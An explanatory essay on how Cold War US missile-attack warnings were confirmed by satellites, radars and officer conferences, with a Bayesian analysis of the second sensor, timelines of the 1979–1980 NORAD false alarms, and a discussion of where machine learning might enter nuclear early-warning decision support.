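# Cold War Human Checks on Nuclear Attack Warnings and What They Imply for AI Decision Support

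## How a missile warning is confirmed, and where AI could enter

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union built networks of satellites, radars and command centres to detect nuclear missiles in flight. Both networks produced false alarms, and each time someone recognised the error before a leader ordered a launch. Militaries now want to add machine learning to the systems that detect and assess attacks, using software that learns patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Supporters and opponents both cite the Cold War alarms. To judge who is right, it helps to know how a warning travels from a sensor to a head of government, and who can stop it on the way.

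Missile warning is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the set of sensors, links, command centres and procedures that a state uses to detect attack and direct its nuclear forces. By some estimates, the American version consists of about 250 separate systems (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe its basic requirement as "always/never", meaning that a launch order from the president must always get through and a weapon must never go off by accident or without that order. Most public information about warning procedure concerns the American system, because Moscow has disclosed far less.

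### From the launch to the president

A long-range ballistic missile burns its engines for the first few minutes of flight and then coasts. Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust during the burn. Ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom detect the missile as it coasts towards its target.

A 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the country's nuclear forces, describes how these signals are processed. Hayes (2026) reviews the redacted text in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. Detection means picking out a launch from background noise such as aurora, solar glare and interference. Discrimination means working out from the missile's direction and location whether it threatens the United States or its interests. Notification sends the result to the command centres. The commander of NORAD, the joint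 US-Canadian warning command, then assesses whether North America is under attack. STRATCOM makes the assessment if the responsible command cannot.

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives timings in minutes for these steps during a Russian missile attack. Blair had served as a launch officer for Minuteman, the American land-based missile. The last column below applies the same timings to an attack by a submarine-launched missile that lands ten minutes after launch.

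| Step | Minutes after launch | Minutes left if a submarine missile lands at minute 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A satellite detects the exhaust plume | 1 | 9 |
| Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat | 4 | 6 |
| If confidence is medium or high, staff reach the president and available advisers | 4–9 | 6–1 |
| STRATCOM's commander briefs the president on the threat and the response options | 9–10 | 1–0 |
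| Ground radars detect the missiles and warning teams confirm the attack | 10–15 | none |
| The president hears updates and deliberates | 10–17 | none |
| The president gives an order and proves their identity; the Pentagon transmits it | 17–20 | none |
| Missile crews authenticate the order and fire | 20–27 | none |
| Warheads from land-based missiles begin to explode | 27–30 | |

On this schedule, the president hears about the attack and the options for responding before the radars detect anything, and is already deliberating when confirmation arrives.

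Blair estimates that a president would have up to seven minutes to deliberate. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, puts it at two or three minutes at best, after officials have established that the attack is real. The gap narrows if the president waits for radar confirmation at minute 15, which would leave two minutes on Blair's schedule.

Submarines can fire from much closer. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) gives 15 to 30 minutes' warning for an intercontinental attack but only minutes for a submarine-launched one, which The Defense Post's *How to Increase Nuclear Crisis Stability* (2023) puts at perhaps 5 to 10 minutes. The short warning is partly due to the flight path. *Depressed trajectory SLBMs* (Gronlund and Wright, 1992) calculated that existing submarine missiles could fly a flatter path than usual and hit bomber bases up to about 2,000 kilometres away. The flight would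 take about as long as land-based missiles need to launch. Radars facing the sea would probably detect such a missile sooner than the table suggests, so the steps would overlap. Even so, with five minutes' warning, the first warheads would land about a minute after the warning teams gave their initial confidence report.

### Why the minutes matter

The time pressure comes mostly from missiles in fixed silos. Bombers can take off and submarines can hide, but silos cannot move. Launch on warning means launching a retaliatory strike on sensor evidence of an attack, before the incoming warheads explode. American officials have often called this "launch under attack." A president could wait for explosions to confirm whether the alarm was real, but only by giving up this option. Otherwise, the president must decide on sensor data alone, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

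Declassified records collected by the National Security Archive (2019) show that the option to launch under attack developed as sensors improved. Radars gave about fifteen minutes' warning in the early 1960s. Infrared satellites extended the warning time in the early 1970s, and by the end of the decade planners had written launch under attack into the war plan. Harold Brown, later secretary of defense, thought the option would make a Soviet strike on the silos risky and unattractive. William Odom, a White House military aide, advised cancelling it in 1979. He thought the warning systems were "just not good enough" and pointed out that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. Later presidents kept the option. Vladimir Putin's public remarks in 2018 suggest that Russia has a similar posture.

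How much pressure a president would feel is disputed. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) note in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, that administrations of both parties have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning. Submarines at sea would survive an attack on the silos and could retaliate later. The researchers argue that the pressure would be high only if a massive strike seemed likely to destroy most of the American force, which they consider extremely unlikely. Their point about policy is fair, but the equipment and procedures still give a president the option to launch on warning, and a false alarm of a massive strike would look like the case in which they expect high pressure.

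### False alarms and missed attacks

A warning system can report an attack that is not happening (a false alarm, or false positive) or fail to report a real one (a missed attack, or false negative). For its regional warning units, STRATCOM's instruction defines a "false report" as a released report of a missile event that did not occur or did not meet the reporting criteria, and a "mission failure" as a genuine event that an operator did not release.

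Reducing false alarms tends to increase missed launches, and vice versa. Suppose software scores every infrared flash from 0 to 100 for how closely it resembles a missile launch, and operators report everything above 60. Sunlight glinting off a cloud sometimes scores 70, so they raise the threshold to 80. This removes the glints from the reports, but it also removes a real missile that scored 75 because its plume was dim or partly hidden. In the instruction, STRATCOM calls the link between performing the warning task and the rate of anomalous reports "adjustable" and acknowledges that the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated".

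The right threshold therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Hayes found that STRATCOM sets it differently for different threats. For short-range missiles aimed at troops in a region, commanders want the fastest possible report and accept more false ones, because a soldier who takes shelter unnecessarily loses little, but warning of an attack on the United States has to be "unambiguous". The balance can also shift with events. In peacetime the regional warning units require an operator to take two separate actions before releasing a missile report, but in a crisis a site commander may cut this to one.

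Better evidence can reduce false alarms and missed attacks at once, because it moves the scores of real launches and false ones further apart. This is the main technical hope for AI in warning, and *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) presents it as a possible benefit. More time also helps if someone uses it to gather evidence.

### Three Cold War checks

Under the American practice officially called dual phenomenology, an attack warning needs support from two independent sources that rely on different physics, normally infrared satellites and ground radars. For example, solar glare that fools an infrared detector should not produce a radar echo.

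When a warning appears, officers at several command centres also join a call to compare information, and more senior people join if the threat still looks real. Chambers and colleagues describe analysts weighing the international situation as well as the sensor data. A warning of a mass attack deserves more doubt during a quiet week than in the middle of a war.

Sometimes a single person has refused to believe the alarm. The best-known example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer who attributed a reported American attack to computer error on 26 September 1983. No procedure guaranteed that judgement, so it is the hardest of the checks to write into a system.

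### Four places where machine learning could enter

Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that existing early-warning systems use rule-based software to identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators for validation. Planners have historically preferred software whose reasoning they could predict and verify. This is harder with a model that has learned patterns from data, and how much that matters depends on where in the warning process the model is used.

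One place AI could enter is the processing of data from a single sensor. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force to remove false missile tracks based on an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other models could compare a plume with those of earlier launches or detect a faulty sensor. If a model misinterprets the satellite data, radar data can still reveal the error, as long as the radars do not depend on the same model.

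Machine learning could also combine data from several sensors into a single track, score or assessment, which engineers call sensor fusion. NORAD already has a system named Pathfinder that draws on more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. Before Pathfinder, the data sat in separate systems and operators could not see it all together. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, expect AI-driven fusion to reduce false positives and help tell real warheads from decoys. But an officer who sees only the merged result may not learn, for example, that the satellite reported a launch and the radar detected nothing.

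The next step is interpretation. Even an accurate picture of a missile in flight does not show why it was fired, since the same track might belong to a test, a limited strike or the start of a general war. Software could summarise the picture, add intelligence reports and offer a judgement of intent. Agahi doubts that AI would grasp enough of the political and military context to do this well. Developers also have no real-world data from a nuclear conflict to train such a model on, as Higgins (2025) points out in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*.

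Finally, a model could recommend a response. Saltini and colleagues describe systems that would reorder targets and response options as new launch data arrive. A bad recommendation could do harm even if the warning was correct, for example by ranking a large strike first when the attack was small.

All four uses are decision support, in which software detects, classifies, summarises or recommends but has no authority to launch weapons. The current dispute is mostly about these uses, and much less about letting a machine fire. An exception is the 2019 argument by Lowther and McGiffin, quoted in *Out of the Loop Again*, that the United States might need an automated strategic response system based on AI. But STRATCOM's stated policy is to keep a human "in the loop", meaning that a person must act before the process continues. China, France and the United Kingdom have also promised human control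 over the decision to launch.

The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* calls that principle necessary but "woefully insufficient". Higgins argues that people who often work with AI can come to rely on it too heavily and hesitate to override it, so human control of the final decision may not stop an earlier error. A president with sole authority to launch could still see only information that software had filtered, merged and explained.

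This is why the details of the old false alarms matter. A human's presence alone doesn't explain why disaster was avoided, so we need to identify what stopped the error in each case and whether it depended on separate streams of data or on human interpretation. If separate streams stopped the error, merging them could remove the safeguard even with every officer still in place. If interpretation stopped it, the streams matter less than what the officer knew, how much time there was, and whether anything on the screen gave a reason for doubt.

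## Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree

Dual phenomenology works because a missile produces two unrelated signals. Its engines give off heat that an infrared satellite can detect, and its body reflects ground radar signals whether or not the engines are burning. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, applies the term to a single launch that sensors from more than one "family" have detected. The purpose was to avoid mistaking a natural phenomenon for an enemy missile. Sunlight glinting off a cloud can look like exhaust to an infrared telescope but returns no radar echo, while orbiting debris returns an echo but has no exhaust.

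The two reports have to arrive at about the same time and agree roughly on where the missile came from and where it will land. Agreement could be hard to establish because satellites and radars observe from different positions. Marsh notes that if the two sensors placed the same launch in different spots, the system might display two launches, and that debris could make four or five missiles look like thirty.

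Dual phenomenology is easy to confuse with two other checks. In the first, officers at NORAD call the sensor's ground station to ask whether its operators see the same launch on their screens. This can expose a fault between the sensor and the command centre, where the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 arose, but it doesn't add a second sensor. In the second, "stereo" coverage, which Hayes found in STRATCOM's 2011 instruction, two infrared satellites observe the same plume from different angles. This locates the missile more accurately, and a glint that reaches one satellite may miss the other. But both satellites measure heat, so a large fire or explosion could register on both.

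### How the practice arose

The radars came before the satellites. The United States began seriously planning infrared warning satellites in 1957, according to the National Security Archive (2007), but early test satellites had repeated problems. Scientists who reviewed the project doubted that the sensors would ever work, partly because they expected sunlit clouds to cause false alarms. The Space Review dates the test flights of an improved version, Program 461, to 1963–1966. These flights showed that the idea was sound.

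Meanwhile, the military was completing a chain of large radars facing the Arctic, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System. Its third site, in northern England, became fully operational in January 1964. According to a declassified NORAD history from that year, the command planned to make the chain a "high-confidence" system by improving the radars. One improvement would close a gap in coverage of missiles that re-entered the atmosphere at shallow angles. There was no operational satellite to check the radars against.

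That changed with the Defense Support Program, a series of infrared satellites first launched in 1971. By the end of June 1973, four of them had detected 1,014 missile launches, according to The Space Review's *The origins and evolution of the Defense Support Program (part 2)*. The United States therefore could not have routinely compared missiles' heat with their radar echoes before the early 1970s. It is less clear when the comparison became a formal standard, but by 1985 military writers were describing it as settled practice.

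### Is it a rule?

In Marsh's account, the warning process continues even if only one kind of sensor has reported an attack, although people often describe dual phenomenology as a requirement. NORAD's commander reports "high confidence" if more than one family of sensors has confirmed the threat and "low confidence" if only one has. The commander calls a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers, even if the radars have not yet detected anything. Marsh is inconsistent about the missile attack conference, which brings in the president. In one passage it follows a high-confidence assessment, while in another the commander convenes it and reports either high or low confidence.

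Marsh uses "launch under attack" for a launch based on a high-confidence assessment and "launch on warning" for one based on a low-confidence assessment, though other authors use the terms interchangeably. She writes that the United States had only a policy of launch under attack. She expects that any president with peaceful intentions would wait for the second sensor, which is a reasonable prediction but not a restriction on the president.

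An Air Force officer gave a similar account in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985). He wrote that "no significant action" followed a satellite detection until another source had verified it, but he made an exception for "early, substantial single-source evidence". A mass launch that several satellites detected at once might count as such evidence.

The 2011 instruction treats dual phenomenology as a capability the warning system should have. According to Hayes, it defines "warning coverage" as the ability to detect land-based and submarine-launched missiles with both infrared and radar. Staff rate each type of sensor green if it covers at least 75% of the threat area, yellow from 25% to just under 75%, and red below that. Commanders therefore expect one type of sensor to have reduced coverage at times, and the warning system keeps operating when that happens.

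Dual phenomenology is best understood as the standard for reporting high confidence in an attack warning, backed by a strong custom of waiting until both kinds of sensor agree. The weapons can still be launched without that agreement.

### How much a second sensor adds

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate the value of the second sensor. In its odds form, it says:

odds of an attack after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

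The true error rates are secret, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the odds of an attack during some short period are one to a million, and each sensor has a 0.99 chance of detecting a real attack and a 0.001 chance of reporting one that isn't happening. A single alarm is then 0.99 / 0.001 = 990 times more probable if an attack is real than if it is not. This number is called the alarm's likelihood ratio.

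If the satellite reports an attack, the odds become 990 to 1,000,000, or a probability of about 0.1%. The satellite is very accurate, but real attacks are so rare that almost every alarm is false.

Suppose the radar also signals an attack. If its errors are independent of the satellite's, its alarm multiplies the odds by another 990. The combined ratio is 990 × 990 = 980,100, so the odds of an attack are 980,100 to 1,000,000, a probability of about 49.5%. That is about 500 times the probability after the satellite's alarm alone, but a false alarm is still about as likely as a real attack.

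This result depends heavily on the two sensors' false alarms being independent. Suppose that when the satellite gives a false alarm, the radar also gives one 10% of the time. The radar's alarm then has a likelihood ratio of only 0.99 / 0.1 = 9.9. The combined ratio drops to 990 × 9.9 = 9,801, and the probability of an attack drops to about 1%. Each sensor alone is as accurate as before, so testing them separately would not reveal that their false alarms are correlated.

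The table adds a crisis in which the odds of an attack are already one to a thousand, and a case where the radar should be able to detect the missile but doesn't.

| Evidence | Probability of attack, starting from one to a million | Probability of attack, starting from one to a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite alarm only | 0.1% | 49.7% |
| Satellite and radar alarms, independent errors | 49.5% | 99.9% |
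| Satellite and radar alarms, radar repeats 10% of the satellite's false alarms | 1% | 90.7% |
| Satellite alarm, radar detects nothing when it should | 0.001% | 1% |

In the crisis, an alarm from one sensor is as convincing as alarms from two sensors in quiet times. This is mathematically correct if the starting odds of an attack are right, but those odds come from someone's judgement of the political situation. An officer who overestimates the danger will be too ready to believe the first alarm.

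Errors shared by both sensors weaken the evidence from agreement much more than the evidence from disagreement. If the radar repeats 10% of the satellite's false alarms, it still detects nothing in the other 90%. A negative radar reading would then divide the odds of an attack by 90, compared with about 100 if the errors were independent. A second sensor that isn't fully independent is therefore poor at confirming an attack but still good at exposing a false alarm, provided someone can see that the two disagree.

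### Estimates that depend on independence

Marsh likewise assumed that false alarms occur independently and at random when she estimated how often both sensors would give one together. Six false alarms at NORAD between 1978 and 1980 had led to threat assessment conferences, and she took an average of one a year. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and launching a response takes at least three minutes, so the second false alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. The chance of this is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 0.005%. At one false alarm a year, she calculated that the expected wait for such an overlap is more than 19,000 years.

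Marsh estimated that the minimum expected time before an accidental war was one year if the president was willing to act on one sensor. She argues for waiting for the second sensor because of the large gap between the two figures.

The 19,000-year estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that the two sensors' false alarms are independent. If one false alarm in ten came with a matching one on the other sensor, a double alarm would occur about once a decade. Marsh acknowledges some of her omissions, including sabotage and human error. Some of the alarms she counted came from faults in computers that handled data after it left the sensors, and such a fault could in principle put a false satellite report and a false radar report on the same screen.

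Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, reached a far more alarming result from NORAD's figures. They estimated that if the superpowers were ready to launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises. They thought both sides expected a serious crisis to force them into that posture. Marsh had criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting every conference about a possible threat as a false alarm and for assuming that the United States would retaliate automatically if officers took too long to resolve one. Her objections are sound, but her own figure is no more reliable, because nobody had shown that the sensors' errors were independent.

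The sensors' independence also depended on how their data travelled. In 1985 the satellites and the coastal radars that watched for submarine missiles sent their data directly to all four main command posts. NORAD, one of the four, also sent the other three its own analysis, so their officers could compare two separate calculations. Data from the Arctic radars went only to NORAD, which processed it and passed on the result. For an attack over the pole, the satellites and radars used different physics, but the other three command posts relied on NORAD's computers for the radar evidence.

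Both sensors can also correctly detect a missile that is not part of a nuclear attack. The research organisation RAND warned that some events could produce seemingly genuine signs of a launch on both satellites and radars. Its examples include the spread of ballistic missiles to more countries and American plans to put conventional warheads on intercontinental missiles. In these cases, the satellites would detect real heat and the radars a real echo, so their agreement would not reveal that the missile was no threat or carried no nuclear weapon. Correcting the mistake would require a predicted impact point or knowledge of which countries were testing missiles or fighting each other.

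### When the radar should detect something

A radar's failure to detect a missile is evidence against an attack only if the missile should already be in view. Radar beams travel in nearly straight lines and the Earth curves away beneath them, so a distant missile stays hidden until it climbs above the radar's horizon. A radar at sea level can in principle detect an object 200 kilometres up, about where a long-range missile's engines burn out, from roughly 1,600 kilometres away. For an object 1,000 kilometres up, the limit is about 3,400 kilometres.

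Until the missile clears the horizon, the radar will almost certainly detect nothing, whether or not an attack is under way. The likelihood ratio of that result is about 1, so the odds of an attack stay about the same as they were after the satellite warning. Once the missile should be visible, a radar that detects 99% of attacks has only a 1% chance of missing a real one, so detecting nothing becomes strong evidence of a false alarm. A duty officer therefore needs to know when the radar should be able to detect the missile, as well as whether it has.

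The radar must also be working. American planners took the threat of jamming and attacks on their sensors so seriously that they considered treating a sensor outage during a crisis as a sign of attack. A display that shows "no detection" for both a working radar and a failed one would hide such an outage.

Marsh estimated that satellites would take about two minutes to produce a usable report and the system another 30 seconds to evaluate it. Radar detection would follow three to seven minutes later, or 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after launch. Blair's later figure of 10 to 15 minutes for land-based missiles is longer, but it includes the time warning teams need to confirm the attack. The table gives Marsh's estimates of the time that would remain after NORAD's commander took 30 seconds to assess the radar data.

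| | Land-based missile, 30-minute flight | Submarine missile, 12-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes left when radar detects the missile | 20.5–24.5 | 2.5–6.5 |
| Minutes for the president if launching takes 3 minutes | 17–21 | 0–3 |
| Minutes for the president if launching takes 6 minutes | 14–18 | 0 |

Marsh thought six minutes was more realistic, because a genuine launch order would shock and confuse crews. If so, a president who waited for radar to confirm a submarine attack could not launch before the first warheads landed. Her figures for land-based missiles leave the president more time to decide than Blair's, which allow more time to reach and brief the president and to carry out the order.

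### Weapons that delay the second look

A weapon that flies a flatter path than an ordinary ballistic missile stays below the radar horizon for longer. This lengthens the interval between satellite and radar detection, while the total flight time may shrink. Marsh found that a submarine firing from about 500 miles offshore instead of 1,000 could leave no time for a decision.

In the 1960s, American generals worried about a Soviet weapon that would enter orbit and then drop its warhead. If it came over the South Pole, it would avoid the northern radars. Even if it came from the east or west, radars might not detect it until five minutes before impact, according to The Space Review.

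Hypersonic glide vehicles, which Russia has used in Ukraine according to Hays, raise a similar problem. Infrared satellites can detect the rocket launch, but the vehicles then glide through the upper atmosphere and can change course. A radar could detect a glider at an altitude of 50 kilometres from only about 800 kilometres away, and at five kilometres a second the glider would cover that distance in under three minutes. Its manoeuvres also make it harder to match the radar's track to the satellite's earlier report, because the first prediction of where it will land may be out of date.

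Cruise missiles are even harder to detect because they fly low and lack the large rocket plume that the satellites were built to find. Marsh wrote in 1985 that the United States had no policy for responding to them. Hayes doubts that a warning system centred on ballistic missiles can keep up with cruise missiles and drones even now.

Satellites that could track a weapon after its engines burn out would close part of this gap. Because they look down from above, the horizon limits them much less than it limits radar, so they could check a warning sooner. But if they also rely on infrared, both detections would depend on the same physics. Two satellites' errors may still be partly independent, especially if their designs, orbits and ground stations differ. Engineers would have to measure how often both are wrong at the same time before anyone could trust their agreement as much as a radar confirmation.

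### Could one of the two be an AI?

In 2025, Jon Wolfsthal, then director of global risk at the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, asked in WIRED magazine whether one of the two phenomena could be artificial intelligence. He answered that at this stage it could not.

His answer is right, and will remain right as the technology improves, because a model that analyses satellite data makes no measurement of its own. A phenomenon, in this sense, is something physical that a sensor measures. The model's verdict depends only on the satellite's data, so it would add no evidence for someone who had already drawn every possible inference from that data. In Bayesian terms, its likelihood ratio would be 1. If sunlight and a missile plume produced identical satellite data, even a perfect model could not tell them apart, but a radar could.

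In practice, nobody draws every possible inference from the data. Existing software may reduce thousands of measurements to a few features and a report of a launch. A better model might also detect that the light flickers the wrong way or that the source moves too slowly, which could be valuable extra evidence from the same observation.

Using the same illustrative numbers, suppose a model rejects nine out of ten of the satellite's false alarms without rejecting any real launches. The satellite's likelihood ratio rises from 990 to 9,900, so an alarm that passes the model means a 1% probability of attack instead of 0.1%. If an independent radar then also detects the missile, the probability reaches about 91%, compared with 49.5% without the model. The model therefore helps a great deal when added to the radar, but replacing the radar with it would leave officers with a probability of 1% where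 they used to have 49.5%.

To match the radar, the model would have to reject about 999 of every 1,000 false alarms. Showing this with reasonable confidence would require testing it on about 3,000 recorded false alarms and having it reject every one. Such a test might be feasible for false alarms as common as those from solar glare, but it would provide little evidence of how the model would handle a new kind of sensor fault or a deliberate deception that was not in the records.

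Austin Long, a nuclear policy specialist at MIT, is more optimistic about AI in warning. In a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), he argues that AI could speed up the assessment by combining infrared and radar data with records of past launches and with intelligence on an adversary's nuclear readiness or patrol patterns. He considers the risk of an AI false alarm "likely modest" compared with that of the present, partly automated system. Experts at the roundtable for which he wrote the paper were more cautious and said that using AI to integrate early-warning data might increase the risk of accidental error.

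The new evidence in Long's proposal comes from the intelligence reports and launch records. A report that an adversary's submarines are all in port could legitimately lower the odds of an attack. Whether the combined assessment is safer depends on how accurate those reports are and whether their errors are independent of the sensors' errors, but Long gives no figures for either.

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, told Breaking Defense (2025) that he would expect AI to "fail catastrophically" in a nuclear crisis because it lacks training data from real nuclear wars. This objection is stronger for software that judges an adversary's intent than for software that recognises rocket plumes, since satellites had already recorded over a thousand launches by 1973. Scharre's broader claim that AI cannot adapt to novelty is also harder to defend now that general-purpose models can solve research problems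 that were new to them. But success on problems whose answers people can check is weak evidence of reliability in a crisis, when they may have only minutes to check.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation suggests using several algorithms trained on different data, and says decision-makers should always be able to check AI conclusions against independent sources. Different training data would help if one model had learned something false, but not if all the models received the same faulty satellite feed. Agreement between models that share a feed should therefore not count as dual phenomenology. A related problem arises if one model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, because an error in that model could affect both readings.

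*The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) reports that, as far as Wolfsthal could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how to integrate AI into NC3. That would leave no clear rule against counting an AI assessment as a second source. The temptation to do so would be greatest in a submarine attack, when a model could classify the satellite's alarm as real within seconds and radar confirmation might come too late to use. Officers would then have two reports of an attack, both based on the same flash of infrared light.

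## The NORAD false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Four times in 1979 and 1980, faults in NORAD's computer system caused American warning displays to show false Soviet attacks. Satellites and radars detected no attack on any of these occasions. Declassified memos show, almost minute by minute, how officers recognised the errors and what they did in the meantime.

### Three levels of conference

Four command posts compared warning data. NORAD's was in Colorado, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, had one in Nebraska. The other two were the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon and a backup centre in Maryland.

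When a sensor or display showed a possible missile, duty officers at these posts joined a missile display conference. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), gives a count of more than 3,700 routine conferences of this kind in eighteen months, so joining one was a regular part of the officers' work.

Air & Space Forces Magazine described the procedure as it stood in 1985. While the Pentagon opened the conference, NORAD's command director contacted the sensor sites directly, then told the other posts whether the launch threatened North America. Operators at the newer coastal radars also reported how confident they were in a detection.

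If a threat seemed possible, officers moved up to a threat assessment conference. This brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and triggered steps to protect the forces, such as preparing airborne command posts for take-off. As of October 1980, nobody had convened a missile attack conference, the level that included the president.

SAC also had its own procedure, which let its duty controller order bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines without waiting for any conference. *False Missile Alerts* (1980) records the reason Harold Brown, by then secretary of defense, gave President Jimmy Carter. SAC had kept some armed bombers in the air in the 1950s and 1960s, but they now waited on the ground, so crews had to get ready on any missile warning, however unlikely it might later turn out to be.

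A real Soviet launch shows how the procedure normally worked. On the night of 14 March 1980, the Soviet Union fired submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, for troop training. The sensors correctly detected the launch, but the range of possible impact points for one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. SAC raised its readiness at 21:30 and the threat assessment conference began at 21:32, as Odom recorded in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980). The conference ended five minutes later, after further data allowed officers to determine that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

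Officers did not always follow the procedure exactly. On 3 October 1979, one of three west coast radars reported with high confidence that a submarine missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had detected a rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, wrote that the Pentagon duty officer should technically have started a call that included Brown and Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser. The officers had considered it, but put Odom into a threat assessment conference instead.

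### A simulated attack on live displays

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays showed a mass missile attack, and its computers automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The attack was a simulation. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that NORAD had been testing attack-simulation software, and the test data somehow reached the live displays. This corrects newspaper reports that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, which Wright (2015) repeats in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the precise failure could not be replicated. His staff had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request was refused for lack of funds.

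The display was convincing enough that the Pentagon immediately called a threat assessment conference. Brown described the next few minutes in a report to Carter, which Odom forwarded with *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies, because some sensor data reached them without passing through NORAD. NORAD's staff found contradictions at about the same time. Their display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the way, but the radars that watched for such missiles were working normally and had detected none. The satellites were also working and had detected no launches. Officers concluded in under six minutes that the warning was false. The State Department repeated that figure for American allies in *TNF* (1979).

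Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. Accounts differ on how the nuclear forces responded. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear unit. Wright, however, reports that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the records, but he was defending a system he was responsible for.

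### 3 June 1980

The 1980 alarms had a different cause. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts so they could check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May, a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the display in Maryland showed 9,000 for about as long. Officers took no action, but NORAD began to investigate.

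The alarm on 3 June lasted much longer. Most of the details come from three documents: Brown's memo to Carter of 7 June (Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980); Budura's NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (1980); and Hart and Goldwater's report. Pavel Podvig, an analyst of nuclear forces, compared them in 2023, and the table uses his clock times.

| Time | Minutes from first false display | Event |
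|---|---|---|
| 02:25 | 0 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200 |
| 02:27 | 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to board and start their engines |
| 02:28 | 3 | NORAD reports "all clear" because no sensor has detected anything |
| 02:29 | 4 | SAC changes its posture, probably by telling crews to shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 02:31 | 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles, supposedly from Arctic radar data |
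| 02:37 | 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 02:39 | 14 | The Pentagon convenes a missile display conference; soon afterwards a display shows 220 land-based missiles that have already landed |
| 02:40 | 15 | NORAD assesses the data as false |
| 02:49 | 24 | The Pentagon duty officer convenes a threat assessment conference |
| 02:51 | 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
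| 02:54 | 29 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 02:57 | 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 02:58 | 33 | SAC ends its alert |

NORAD had therefore ruled out an attack at least twice before the threat assessment conference began. Hart and Goldwater describe an even earlier occasion, when SAC telephoned NORAD about the first false numbers and learned that NORAD had no sign of a launch. They also found that, by the time of the missile display conference, all four command posts were convinced the data were wrong.

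It is unclear why the duty officer then moved to a higher level. Hart and Goldwater say he wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. In his memo, Brown mentions only that the Pentagon asked NORAD for an assessment when the conference began. Podvig considers the senators' explanation much too generous because it doesn't account for the delay or explain why closing an alarm that nobody believed required going to a higher level.

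Pacific Command launched its aircraft because a threat assessment conference had begun, and the aircraft stayed up for several hours. Budura's chronology appears to show that the false numbers stopped at 02:43 and that NORAD then switched off its output to the other posts. If so, the aircraft took off eight minutes after the last false number.

The accounts conflict in several places. Hart and Goldwater write that the aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, while Brown's memo mentions the launch before NORAD's assessment. Both could be right, since NORAD gave its assessment more than once.

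The movements of the president's emergency command aircraft, near Washington, are less clear. According to a Pentagon fact sheet circulated by Brzezinski (1980), it taxied into position for take-off. A senior officer then told the crew to stay there because submarine missiles no longer appeared on the Pentagon's displays. Podvig places that order at about 02:29. But according to Brown's memo, submarine missiles first appeared at the Pentagon at 02:37, so the order may have come later.

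Officials also gave very different figures for how long the alarm lasted. In *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Bartholomew (1980) told the secretary of state that each June alarm lasted about three minutes. Brown told Carter that the appropriate people had recognised the error within two or three minutes. His account is consistent with NORAD's "all clear" at 02:28, but the military took another half an hour to stand down.

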